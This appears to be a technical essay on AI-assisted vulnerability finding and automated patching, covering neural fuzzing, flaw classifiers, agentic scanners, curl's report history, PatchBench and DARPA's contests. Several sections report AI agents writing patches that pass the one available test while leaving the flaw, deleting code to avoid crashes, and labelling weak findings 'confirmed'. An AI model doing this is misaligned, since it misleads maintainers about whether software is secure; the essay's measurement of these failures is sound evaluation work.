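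Researchers disagree about whether a later approach, which uses neural networks, beats standard fuzzers. Small changes to an input often have no effect on which code runs, until one more has a large effect. *NEUZZ* (2018) approximated this jumpy behaviour with a smooth neural network, which makes it easier to calculate promising changes. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae and Eisele, 2023) re-tested this family of fuzzers using more than 11 years of processor time, and found that the original claims did not hold and that standard fuzzers almost always did better. *Comment on Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) replied that the re-test contained serious programming errors and that NEUZZ consistently beats AFL once these are fixed. Both sides could be partly right, since AFL is only one of the standard fuzzers, but an advantage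 that can disappear with the test set-up is hard to rely on.

### Classifiers for flawed functions

Unlike a fuzzer, a classifier can look for flaws in code without running it. The DeepCode project at Draper and Boston University (unrelated to DeepCoder) trained a classifier to decide whether a function contains a flaw. According to Boston University, Peter Chin, a professor there, had the idea while telling his students about a neural network that learned to recognise cats in videos.

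*Automated software vulnerability detection with machine learning* (Harer, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained on about 786,000 C and C++ functions from Debian and GitHub. The software split each function into words and symbols, gave the variables neutral names and turned each word or symbol into a list of numbers. A neural network then slid filters along the sequence, much as image classifiers do with pictures, and a large set of decision trees turned the filters' output into a score.

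The labels came from the Clang static analyzer because nobody had checked hundreds of thousands of functions by hand. The analyzer examines code without running it and warns about patterns listed in its rules. A function with at least one security-related warning counted as flawed.

The best model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen flawed function higher than a randomly chosen sound one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.49. This is roughly the average precision (the share of alarms that are right) over all levels of recall (the share of flawed functions that set off an alarm). Guessing would give about 0.04, because 3.8% of the test functions were labeled flawed.

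The classifier's good scores are a poor guide to how it would do on new code, partly because it learned to predict warnings from Clang, a freely available tool. If Clang missed a flaw, the function was labelled sound, and the classifier was marked wrong for flagging it. Harer and colleagues planned to add labels from other sources.

Duplicate functions are another problem, because programmers copy code between projects and a classifier can memorize the labels of functions in its training set. Harer and colleagues removed every function that was identical to another apart from its variable names, and they warn that scores can be too high without this step. But they had also collected several releases of the same software, so the training set could still contain one version of a function and the test set another that differed by one line.

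Real flaws are also much rarer than in the test set. Let r be the share of functions that are flawed, t the share of flawed functions that the classifier catches, and f the share of sound functions that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is right is

P(flawed | alarm) = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

Suppose t is 50% and f is 2%. These rates are invented but plausible for a classifier with the scores above. The table applies them to the test set and to new code in which one function in 1,000 is flawed.

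| | Test set | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 97,992 | 100,000 |
| Flawed functions | 3,724 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 1,862 | 50 |
| False alarms | 1,885 | 1,998 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 2.4% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but on the new code a programmer has to read about 41 alarms to find one flaw. Each alarm comes without an explanation or an input to test it with. Jacob Harer himself described such networks to Boston University as "very much black box models".

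### How agents search in 2026

An agent can back up its alarm with evidence. If it examined the server with the copying routine, it would first map the code and find where messages arrive from the network. It would then follow a message to the routine, see that nothing compares the number with the length of the text, and hypothesize that a large number leaks memory. To test this, it would start a test copy of the server with a sanitizer, send "5000, hello" and check for an error report. If there was none, it would revise or drop the hypothesis. If the sanitizer did report an error, the message would be a proof of vulnerability, which a maintainer could run without having to trust the agent.

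Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, has published the design of one such system, the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes the harness's stages.

1. An agent maps the code, works out what kind of software it is and marks parts to skip, such as test directories. A person reviews this threat model before the search continues.
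2. Agents go through every remaining file to find the places where user input enters.
3. For each of these places, an agent collects related code from elsewhere, such as permission checks.
4. Other agents form hypotheses. Some look for missing permission checks, others for ways in which a user's text could end up running as a command.
5. Several agents assess each hypothesis, with settings that make their reasoning vary more than usual. One more agent combines their answers and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, disproven or rejected.
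6. Mandiant's consultants reproduce the exploit, run the proof of concept and check that no other safeguard blocks it. They throw out findings that fail.

In the fifth stage, "confirmed" means only that the agents' reasoning supported the hypothesis. People run the exploit, which is the decisive test. They also review the threat model, where a mistake could exclude the directory that contains the flaw. Consultants also wrote the rules that the agents use to check their conclusions.

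Much of the work goes into the ordinary software around the models. Cloudflare, which built its own system, explains that a security analysis needs hundreds of separate investigations. A prompt can't store their results, remove duplicates or resume after an interruption, so separate software has to do it.

According to SecurityBrief, Mandiant grades its system on programs written for the purpose, with planted flaws that experts have verified. The company avoids public collections of flaws because the models may have seen them in training, a problem that also affects coding benchmarks. Planted flaws, however, can be easier to find than those that programmers make by accident.

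### What the yields mean

Over ten months, Mandiant's system scanned tens of millions of lines of code and produced tens of thousands of findings. During an investigation into stolen company code, it found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days. Dozens of the flaws it has found in web extensions and open-source projects qualify for the public CVE catalogue. Twelve had an entry when Mandiant published its account, and another dozen were going through disclosure.

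These numbers aren't enough to calculate a success rate, because Help Net Security doesn't say how many of the tens of thousands of findings the consultants checked, or how many they threw out. Dividing the 12 catalogue entries by the number of findings would understate the success rate, because flaws in a client's private code don't normally get an entry. The system clearly finds real flaws, but it is unclear how much human work each one takes.

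Anthropic (2026) provides better totals for calculating accuracy, on a public page that tracks what its Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real. The earlier classifier would have had a far lower share of correct reports on code where flaws are rare.

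But the rate applies only to the one-sixth of candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or serious, so this sample is not random, and the other 31,590 may well contain more mistakes. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the outside check and warns that some could be false. The reviewers work for firms that Anthropic engaged, although they reproduce each problem instead of just reading the report.

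"Real" also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one, and it knew of 629 patches.

The published entries include flaws that a fuzzer looking for crashes would miss. One in the encryption library wolfSSL let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Another gave outsiders administrator rights in the chat program Rocket.Chat. Finding such flaws is probably the biggest advance over the tools of 2017, because an agent can work out what code is supposed to do and notice that it does something else.

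### What changed at curl

Even when Anthropic's reviewers decide that a bug exists, only the project's maintainers can say whether it matters to them. The best record of maintainers' experience comes from curl, a tool and library for transferring data with an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described for more than a year how AI has changed the reports curl receives.

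Stenberg told a radio reporter, in KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, that curl got 185 reports in 2025 and that fewer than 5% described real security problems. He was convinced that AI had generated the bogus ones. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

Better tools had already appeared by then. In autumn 2025, two researchers with AI-based analysers sent the curl project more than 400 suspected problems, although it already used several conventional analysers and constant fuzzing. The first list, of over 200, led to about 50 fixes. Stenberg noticed that the new tools could compare the code with its comments and with network protocol specifications. They could also examine code for systems where the curl developers can't run their usual analysers.

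Stenberg writes in his blog post *ignore the slop* that made-up reports have been "practically gone" since spring 2026. In April he put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16% on his blog and at about one in ten on the radio. Meanwhile, the number of reports roughly doubled again. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and AI had played some part in every report of the previous few months.

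The maintainers now have the opposite problem from 2025, because they can't dismiss the reports without reading them. The reports are hundreds of lines long, and AI tools are still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public to get help with the load.

A few days later, curl joined a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the first batch of findings, which listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five of them, or 11%. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The change proposed for the remaining finding would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix.

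Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, which is close to the 94.2% from Anthropic's reviewers, but 11% met the maintainers' standard for a vulnerability. I would not apply that lower figure to other projects, because curl's code is unusually well tested, the project had recently made that standard stricter, and the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Still, the example shows that most reports can describe real problems even when few of those problems are dangerous.

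### A reported flaw and a clean scan

Anyone who reports a vulnerability should include an input that triggers it, and someone else should have run that input on an unmodified copy of the current version. This is reasonable to ask now that agents can write such inputs quickly. A crash alone is not enough, because the test may call an internal function with values that the finished program never passes to it.

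Attackers can't always reach a real flaw. In September 2025, a researcher correctly identified a flaw in an old login method that curl supported for file transfers. But the feature was broken in another way that made the flaw unreachable, and the maintainers removed the feature. Other reports describe flaws that depend on combinations of options hardly anyone would use. A bug report should therefore state what the attacker has to control and what they gain, and the maintainers should check whether they already know about the bug.

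The reliability of a "confirmed" vulnerability depends on who confirmed it. In May 2026, curl received the results of a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug.

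Stenberg warned on daniel.haxx.se that curl had more flaws than those on the short list, and soon afterwards he expected 30 published vulnerabilities by the middle of the year. By November 81 had been confirmed, so people had found dozens more after one of the strongest models examined the program. Some of these flaws may have been in newer code. Curl accepts about 11 changes a day, so even a thorough scan is soon out of date.

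A fuzzing run that finds nothing shows only that the inputs it tried caused no failure that its checks could detect. Such checks miss many flaws. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented 14 of the 81 flaws, and a sanitizer for memory errors would miss most of the other 67. Symbolic execution can prove that an error is impossible, but only for the paths it has examined and the type of error it was looking for.

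A clean result is more convincing if the report lists which version and which parts of the program the tool examined, and what types of failure it could recognise. It also helps to scan a copy of the code with a few known flaws put back in. These flaws should be recent enough that the model can't have seen them in training. If the tool misses them, its clean result on the original code is very weak evidence that the code is secure.

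## Writing a patch and checking that it is right

With a proof of vulnerability, a repair tool can rerun the input after every change to see whether the program still fails. But the proof doesn't specify what the program should do instead. Most of the bad patches described below come from tools that had a good test for the failure but a poor one for correct behaviour.

### Guessing edits and testing them

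Most repair tools follow a procedure that researchers call *generate and validate*.

1. The tool looks for the fault. It runs the tests and ranks the program's statements by suspicion. A statement that runs in the failing tests but not in the passing ones comes near the top.
2. It proposes edits to the suspicious statements.
3. It builds the program with each edit, runs the failing input and the other tests, and discards any edit that fails.
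4. It reports an edit that survives.

The two tests for the server's copying routine are "5, hello" and "5000, hello". Deleting the copy stops the leak but fails the first test, so the tool discards that edit. The correct comparison passes both tests, but so does the bad patch that rejects every number above 1,000. If nobody had written a test for the normal reply, the tool would also keep the edit that deletes the copy.

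The procedure therefore produces plausible patches, some of which are also correct. In *PATCHISLAND*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) say that checking correctness automatically is extremely difficult in large, complex software, so their own repair system aims mainly for plausible patches.

The early tools differed mostly in how they proposed edits. GenProg, which American university researchers introduced in 2009, searched for a patch by mutating the program. It deleted a statement, or copied one from elsewhere in the same program, assuming that a programmer who forgot a check in one place had probably written it in another. It kept the variants that passed the most tests, combined them and mutated them again, but it did not learn from earlier repairs.

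Prophet, which Fan Long and Martin Rinard of MIT presented in 2016, used a model trained on successful human patches from open-source projects. The model scored each candidate by features of the edit and the surrounding code, and Prophet tested the candidates with the highest scores first. The order matters because several candidates may pass the tests, and the programmer is likely to see the first one that passes. A model trained on many patches that compare a length with the size of the data would probably rank the correct comparison above an arbitrary limit of 1,000.

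CodePhage, also from Rinard's group, copied the missing check from another program. According to *Researchers Look to Bots, Big Data to Fix Software Flaws* (Lemos, 2015), it needed two inputs, one that triggered the error and one that didn't. It tried both on a library of other programs to find a suitable donor, transferred the necessary code and checked that the repaired program worked. It fixed 10 errors in seven programs, taking two to ten minutes for each.

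A borrowed check is useful because its author was probably thinking about the file format rather than one failing test. But CodePhage could help only if a donor existed. It concentrated on image formats such as JPEG and PNG, which many programs read. A server with its own private message format would have no donor. Lemos also expected legal trouble from copying code from copyrighted programs.

### What GenProg had really fixed

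In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs, at a cost of about $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches in 2015 and found that most of them didn't actually pass the tests. Errors in the scripts that ran the tests had hidden the failures. Some scripts checked only that the program had exited normally and ignored its output. Most of the patches that did pass were still wrong, and nearly all of them amounted to deleting functionality. By their count, GenProg had correctly fixed two of the 105 bugs.

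Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as GenProg. As with random search in neural network design, a much simpler method had matched an elaborate one. The main problem was that the tests covered too little, so a patch could pass them by deleting a feature they didn't check. Such a patch can make software less secure, because the deleted code may have been a safety check, and some of the patches did introduce new vulnerabilities.

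Language models have not solved this problem. When Kim and colleagues combined several repair agents, they noticed that some quickly produced patches that removed a function or made it return early, and that these patches passed if the project had few tests. If the system had run the agents in parallel and accepted the first plausible patch, it would usually have accepted a patch from one of these agents. They therefore ran the more careful agents first.

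### Getafix and SapFix at Facebook

Facebook was an early industrial user of automated repair. In 2018 it described two tools that narrowed the task enough that their guesses were usually worth a programmer's time. One, Getafix, learned patterns from the company's past code changes. If engineers had often fixed a certain warning by adding a check for a missing value, Getafix could suggest the same change, adapted to the new code, the next time the warning appeared.

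SapFix tried to fix crashes that Sapienz, Facebook's automatic testing tool, found in the company's mobile apps. If a recent change had caused the crash, SapFix could propose undoing all or part of that change. Otherwise it tried templates based on earlier human fixes, and if none fitted, it tried small mutations like GenProg's. It tested the candidate patches and sent those that passed to an engineer, who decided whether to accept one.

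These tools fixed routine bugs, and Facebook did not present them as a way to repair security flaws in other people's software. A company can often fix a bug it has just introduced by undoing the change, but this does not help with the many vulnerabilities that have been in the code for years. Facebook also had a person review every fix, so SapFix could be useful even if many of its suggestions were wrong.

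### A fix in the wrong half of the program

By 2026, general coding agents could write a plausible patch for almost any flaw that came with a crashing input. SEC-bench contains 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs, and for each one it gives the agent the code, a sanitizer report and a proof of vulnerability. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, ran OpenAI's agent Codex on it with the GPT-5.6 Sol model and a limit of $5 per task, and 97.3% of the patches passed. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRepair*, report an average of 93.11% for their own repair system. But SEC-bench tests a patch only against the one proof of vulnerability that the agent already has.

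One of its tasks, a 2022 flaw in mruby, shows what such a score can hide. mruby is a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. The compiler passes the arguments of a function call separately if there are 14 or fewer. If there are more, it has to pack them into an array, which the virtual machine has to unpack.

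In one type of assignment, the compiler adds two arguments to those in the list, so it should start packing when the list has 13. The compiler set this limit correctly, but a later line compared the number of listed arguments with 14. An assignment with 13 listed arguments therefore produced 15 separate values. The virtual machine counted 15, treated one of the values as the address of an array and read memory outside the program's data.

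The crash happens in the virtual machine, so the sanitizer report points there. mruby's developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value is an array. The proof of vulnerability no longer caused a crash, and SEC-bench counted the task as solved.

The agent's patch fails in two ways. It protects only one of several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. And if the first argument is itself an array, the new check passes. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it held all the arguments, and the program continues with the wrong values and no error message.

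Agents often repair the place where a program crashes. In SEC-bench, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function on the *crash trace*, the list of functions that were active when the program failed. This is often the right place, but in 92 tasks the developers had fixed the bug elsewhere. For those tasks, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the trace and passed the test.

### Remembered fixes

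As with SWE-bench, the tasks in SEC-bench and their solutions are public, so a model may be repeating an answer from its training data. Shen and colleagues measured how closely the agents' patches resembled the historical ones with a score they call DiffBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3·B + 0.3·K + 0.2·S + 0.2·D

Each term runs from 0 to 1. B measures how many short sequences of code the two patches share, and K does the same with extra weight on keywords such as "if". S compares the structure of the surrounding code, and D compares how data moves through it. The score distinguishes added lines from removed ones and ignores comments and the wording of error messages. With B = K = 0.9 and S = D = 0.6, the score is 0.78. Shen and colleagues counted anything above 0.75 as probably memorised.

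On average, 25% of the agents' patches exceeded that threshold, compared with 11% when the same models had no tools and received only the flawed piece of code. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra context helps a model recall the old fix.

Some of the similarity may not come from memorisation. Two programmers who understand the copying routine would write nearly the same comparison, and an agent that can read the whole project and run the program has a better chance of understanding it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove memorisation, because the companies don't publish their training data. The 25% figure may therefore be too high, though it could also be too low, since a model can memorise the idea of a fix and write it in different code.

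### How PatchBench works

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make both shortcuts harder. They prepared its 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects in five stages.

1. They took known flaws from a public collection and kept those whose fix lay outside the crash trace.
2. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project. To do this they reversed the developers' fix, which put the flaw back, and searched for the newest version in which the reversed fix still applied, the proof of vulnerability caused the same error and the original fix cured it.
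3. They altered the code around the flaw without changing what it did. They renamed variables, rewrote loops, reordered blocks and moved conditions into new functions, so that the old fix no longer fitted word for word.
4. They inspected every fix by hand, removed unrelated changes and threw out tasks in which the fix had missed the cause. The remaining fix became the *reference patch*.
5. They kept only tasks with a working fuzzer and usable unit tests.

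The fourth stage was needed because human fixes can be as superficial as an agent's. For one flaw in the graphics library Skia, the collection listed a "fix" that only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted, so the old proof stopped working but the flaw remained.

For the first stage, being off the crash trace was not enough. Shen and colleagues also recorded which functions were active when the program first reached the place that needed fixing. If P is that set of functions and C is the set on the crash trace, their overlap is

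ρ = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

which is the number of functions in both sets divided by the number in either. They required ρ to be at most ½. If P has five functions, C has six and three are in both, ρ is 3/8 and the task qualifies. An agent can't solve such a task just by reading upwards from the crash.

A patch then has to pass a security check and a semantic check. For the security check, Shen and colleagues fuzzed each flawed program twice, for ten minutes each time, first with a tool that stays close to the path of the original proof and then with an ordinary fuzzer. The first run produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, and the second a median of 4. A patch fails if any of the crashing inputs still causes a sanitizer error.

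The semantic check runs the agent's patched program on inputs that are harmless in both the flawed program and the reference version, which has the reference patch. The agent's version must not trigger a sanitizer error on these inputs, and its output must match the reference version's. It must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes.

The bad patch for the copying routine would fail both checks. It blocks "5000, hello", but a fuzzer that starts from that message will soon try something like "900, hello", which still causes a leak. A correctly labeled message of 2,000 bytes gets no reply, so the output differs from that of the correct program.

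### The results

Shen and colleagues tested 11 combinations of agent and model, including three systems built for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automated repair. The table shows six of the 11, including two of the contest systems, Atlantis and RoboDuck. The average for the security check is calculated from the individual results.

| Agent and model | Blocks the original proof | Passes the security check | Passes the semantic check | Solved (passes both) |
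|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

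Judging by the original proof alone would inflate the average success rate by a factor of 1.83 (83.1 divided by 45.3) and rank the agents in the wrong order. GPT-5 in OpenHands, an open-source agent, scores far higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash in the first column but solves slightly fewer tasks. The semantic check alone would also be a poor measure. Some weak systems do better on it than on the original proof, presumably because a program that an agent has hardly changed still works normally.

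Raising the spending limit from $5 to $15 per task only increased Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%, and raising it to $25 brought no further gain. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved.

The general coding agents did better than the specialised systems, even when both used the same model. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to design choices that made sense for weaker models. For example, one component of Atlantis can change only a single function per patch. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same ranking on 19 flaws in Java programs, where Claude Code, a general agent, fixed 16 and the best specialised design fixed 13. The sample is small, and the study counted a patch as correct if it blocked the original proof and passed the project's tests.

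Codex produced 81 patches that blocked the original proof but failed PatchBench's checks. In 41 of them, it added a check near the crash that didn't cover other routes to the same flaw. In the chemistry library RDKit, its patch enlarged one list just before the program would have written past the list's end, but other inputs could carry the same bad values into different lists.

The other agents made similar mistakes. In assimp, which reads 3D models, a loop skipped a faulty surface without advancing a counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the shape that the program returned. In the network tool nDPI, one of the contest systems deleted the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. GenProg had also deleted code to remove bugs, but this system uses one of the strongest models of 2026. Less often, an agent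 added a check so broad that it also rejected valid input.

The 59.2% covers only flaws whose fix lies away from the crash, because PatchBench contains no others. In SEC-bench these made up 92 of 300, and an agent would probably do better on a typical crash. However, Shen and colleagues reviewed by hand the patches that had passed the checks and found that 7.1% of those from Codex left the cause partly unfixed. Excluding them would reduce its score to about 55%.

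The checks could also be too strict, since comparing outputs might reject a good patch that handles an odd input differently from the reference. Shen and colleagues examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none fixed the flaw. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one agent.

The measures against memorised answers seem to have worked, since at most 1.4% of the patches from three agents scored above the threshold. But part of that fall must come from the choice of harder flaws. About 40% of the patches changed a completely different place from the reference patch, so they could hardly have resembled it.

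### How CodeMender checks its patches

CodeMender, Google's repair agent, began as a research project at Google DeepMind. Popa and Flynn (2025) report in *Introducing CodeMender* that it contributed 72 security fixes in its first six months to open-source projects, including some as large as 4.5 million lines. In one case, the crash report showed a program writing past the end of its memory, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements. CodeMender found the mistake with a debugger and a code search. PatchBench selects for this type of flaw.

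The research version of CodeMender could use fuzzing, constraint solvers and *differential testing*, which runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. A second language model checked the changes to the code for anything that might break existing behaviour, and CodeMender revised the patch if it found a problem. Human researchers then reviewed every patch before the project's maintainers saw it.

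Google opened a preview of CodeMender to customers in July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*, when a user asks for a fix, CodeMender writes a patch, applies it to a copy of the code in a *sandbox* (an isolated test environment), builds the program, runs its unit tests, and repeats the exploit that had confirmed the flaw. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) add in *Now in preview* that a language model judges whether the patch disrupts the application. A developer has to approve the change before it enters the project's code.

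According to Google Cloud's *Manage sessions and export reports*, a flaw gets the status "FIXED" once CodeMender has applied a patch, compiled the program and shown that the exploit no longer works. Such a patch is plausible in the sense used here. The mruby patch would have passed the exploit check. Whether the unit tests or the judging model would have caught it depends on how good they are, and a model that compares two versions of the code can miss a fault that running the program on a different input would reveal.

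Google has published no success rate for CodeMender. The 72 accepted fixes show that it can write patches that maintainers want, but we can't tell how often it succeeds without knowing how many patches the researchers rejected. In the preview, developers review the patches instead, often with less knowledge of security than the researchers have. The approval step protects them only if they check each patch marked "FIXED" before approving it.

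CodeMender can also rewrite code so that a whole class of mistakes does less harm. Popa and Flynn describe adding annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library in which attackers had exploited an overflow to break into iPhones. The annotations give the length of each stretch of memory, and the compiler uses them to insert bounds checks. In the copying routine, such a check would catch the read past the end of "hello" even though the programmer forgot the comparison. This repair is more robust than guarding against one crash because it doesn't depend on finding every flaw first.

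### Better patches that the tests can't distinguish

If several plausible patches pass every automatic check, they can be told apart only by examining them more closely. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with the paper's own system, Kumushi, on 178 flaws, using the same model for both. Kumushi first fuzzes the program for 12 hours to collect many versions of the crash. It then looks for functions linked to the failure by several kinds of evidence, and gives the 20 most suspicious to an agent.

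Codex and Kumushi did about equally well on automatic checks, even though these included 12 hours of fuzzing for new crashes. Codex produced plausible patches for 86.0% of the flaws and Kumushi for 85.4%. Wang and colleagues then had graduate students with experience in security research compare the patches for the 144 flaws that both tools handled, without knowing which tool wrote which. The students preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and found no difference in 37. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than one in 100 such comparisons.

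Kumushi's advantage over Codex was modest. The raters judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's plausible patches and 77.8% of Codex's repaired the cause of the flaw, a gap that chance could explain. Kumushi also cost more than four times as much per flaw and made unrelated changes more often. The more useful finding is that people could see a difference that even a long fuzzing run missed.

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the automatic test harder as it goes along. One agent writes an exploit, and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program through the same weakness. Every exploit that works becomes a permanent test for later versions of the patch. Ordinary software runs the exploits and records the results, so neither agent can declare its own work a success.

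In 41% of runs on 101 known flaws, the attacking agent found a different working exploit after the patch had blocked the first. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested whether the extra rounds helped by using exploits that the agents had never seen. P2Patch blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fixes also stop, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt by Claude Code. It also blocked 62.5% of the attacks that still work after the official fix, compared with 42.1% for Claude Code.

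That second group exists because human developers leave gaps too. plexus-utils, a library for building Java programs, unpacks archives into a folder. A file named "../escape.txt" in an archive would land outside that folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. A test with only the reported file would have made this fix look correct, but an attacker could still write into a neighbouring folder with a longer name, because "/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f" begins with "/tmp/x/target". The developers fixed this more than nine years later by requiring a path separator after the folder's name.

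### Checking a machine-written patch

These checks are listed roughly from least to most effort. A patch that fails one should go back before anyone spends time on the next.

1. Run the proof of vulnerability on the unpatched program and make sure that it fails there. If the test set-up is broken, any patch will seem to work. P2Patch has a separate result, "inconclusive", for programs that don't build and tests that time out.
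2. Build the patched program, then run the same proof and the project's existing tests. This catches patches that have no effect on the flaw and those that break something the project already tests.
3. Read every changed line. Look first for deleted code and early returns, which is how the nDPI patch avoided its crash. OpenAI advises people who review Codex's security fixes to reject broad rewrites, unrelated clean-up and anything that weakens another protection.
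4. Find out where the bad value first arises and compare that place with the location of the patch. If they differ, ask why. This would have caught the mruby patch, which blocked the original proof and left the cause in place.
5. Attack the patched program with variations of the original proof. Ten minutes of fuzzing close to the original input is a reasonable start for a crash. For flaws that don't cause crashes, such as the one in plexus-utils, another agent or a person has to look for a way around the fix. This step catches patches that fit one input too closely.
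6. Run the old and new versions on a large set of valid inputs and compare the outputs. This catches changes like the one in assimp, and checks that reject too much. Outside a benchmark there is no reference patch to compare with, so a difference may be intended, and somebody has to explain each one.
7. Search the rest of the code for the same mistake. A patch can be correct for the reported routine and leave a copy of the flaw in the next one.
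8. Add the proof and its variations to the project's permanent tests, and check that they fail without the patch. They will then catch a later change that brings the flaw back.

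## Finding and fixing flaws with no human in the loop

Several of those checks need a person to read the changed lines and judge whether a difference in output was intended. DARPA has run two contests for *cyber reasoning systems*, which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Once the final had started, the teams could only watch.

| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
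|---|---|---|
| Final | August 2016, more than eight hours | August 2025, about 143 hours |
| Software | 82 small programs written for the contest | 53 challenges based on real open-source projects |
| What the systems received | Compiled programs | Source code |
| Flaws | Planted | Planted, plus any real ones |
| Opponents | Attacked one another's programs | Worked separately |
| What happened to a patch | The system put it into service | The organisers scored it |

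### Seven system calls and 96 rounds

To send a message or claim more memory, a program has to make a *system call*, a request to the operating system. Linux has several hundred system calls, but the Cyber Grand Challenge ran on a purpose-built system with only seven. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* gives the system's full name as the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, or DECREE. Having so few calls made programs easier to analyse, as GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* explains, and made the contest's attack programs useless on other systems. GrammaTech helped build Xandra, which came second in the contest.

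More than 100 teams signed up for the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2014. In the qualifying round of June 2015, each team's system had 24 hours to work on 131 unfamiliar programs. The system built by the security company Trail of Bits found flaws in 65 of them and rewrote 94. In *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the company concluded that a machine could do the work of a talented software auditor. It came ninth and missed the final, which only seven teams reached.

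The final, on 4 August 2016, had 96 rounds of about five minutes, with up to 15 programs in play at a time. Each of the seven machines ran its own copy of every program. It could replace its copies with patched versions and attack the copies run by the other six. It could also download the other machines' patched versions and search them for remaining flaws.

In the qualifying round, an attack only had to crash the program. In the final, it had to either crash the program with chosen values in two of the processor's registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction, or read four bytes from a page of random data. The first result represented taking over the program, and the second represented stealing a secret. The flaw in the server's copying routine would allow the second kind of attack.

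### When a patch costs more than the flaw

Besides security, the organisers scored whether patched programs still worked. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the formula. In every round, a machine earned for each program

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Security was 2 if no opponent exploited the machine's copy in that round, and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n is the number of opponents whose copies the machine exploited. Availability ranged from 0 to 1. The organisers tested each patched program on automatically generated inputs, compared its memory use and speed with the original's, and took the worse of the two results. A slowdown of up to 5% carried no penalty, but beyond that the score fell quickly.

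Installing a patch also took the program out of service for a whole round, during which it earned no points. Price and colleagues wanted to imitate real companies, for which downtime is expensive.

These rules made it a gamble to patch a program before anyone had attacked it. Suppose a program has N rounds left, and opponents would exploit the original in E of them. Leaving aside the points for attacks, the original earns 200N − 100E. A patch that stops every attack but reduces availability to a earns 200a(N − 1), because it forfeits one round. So patching pays only if

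E > 2N − 2a(N − 1)

For a perfect patch (a = 1), this means more than two exploited rounds. The average program stayed in play for about 17 rounds. Over that period, a patch that reduces availability by 5% is worthwhile only if there are at least four exploited rounds, and one that reduces it by 10% only if there are at least six.

Attacks were much rarer than that. Opponents exploited only 20 of the 82 programs during the final. The totals from fuzyll's (2016) analysis of the raw scoring data, *the only winning move*, imply about three exploited rounds per program. Perfect patches for every program would therefore have gained a few points, but patches that reduced availability by 5% would have lost some. Price and colleagues conclude that the best plan was to patch only after a successful attack.

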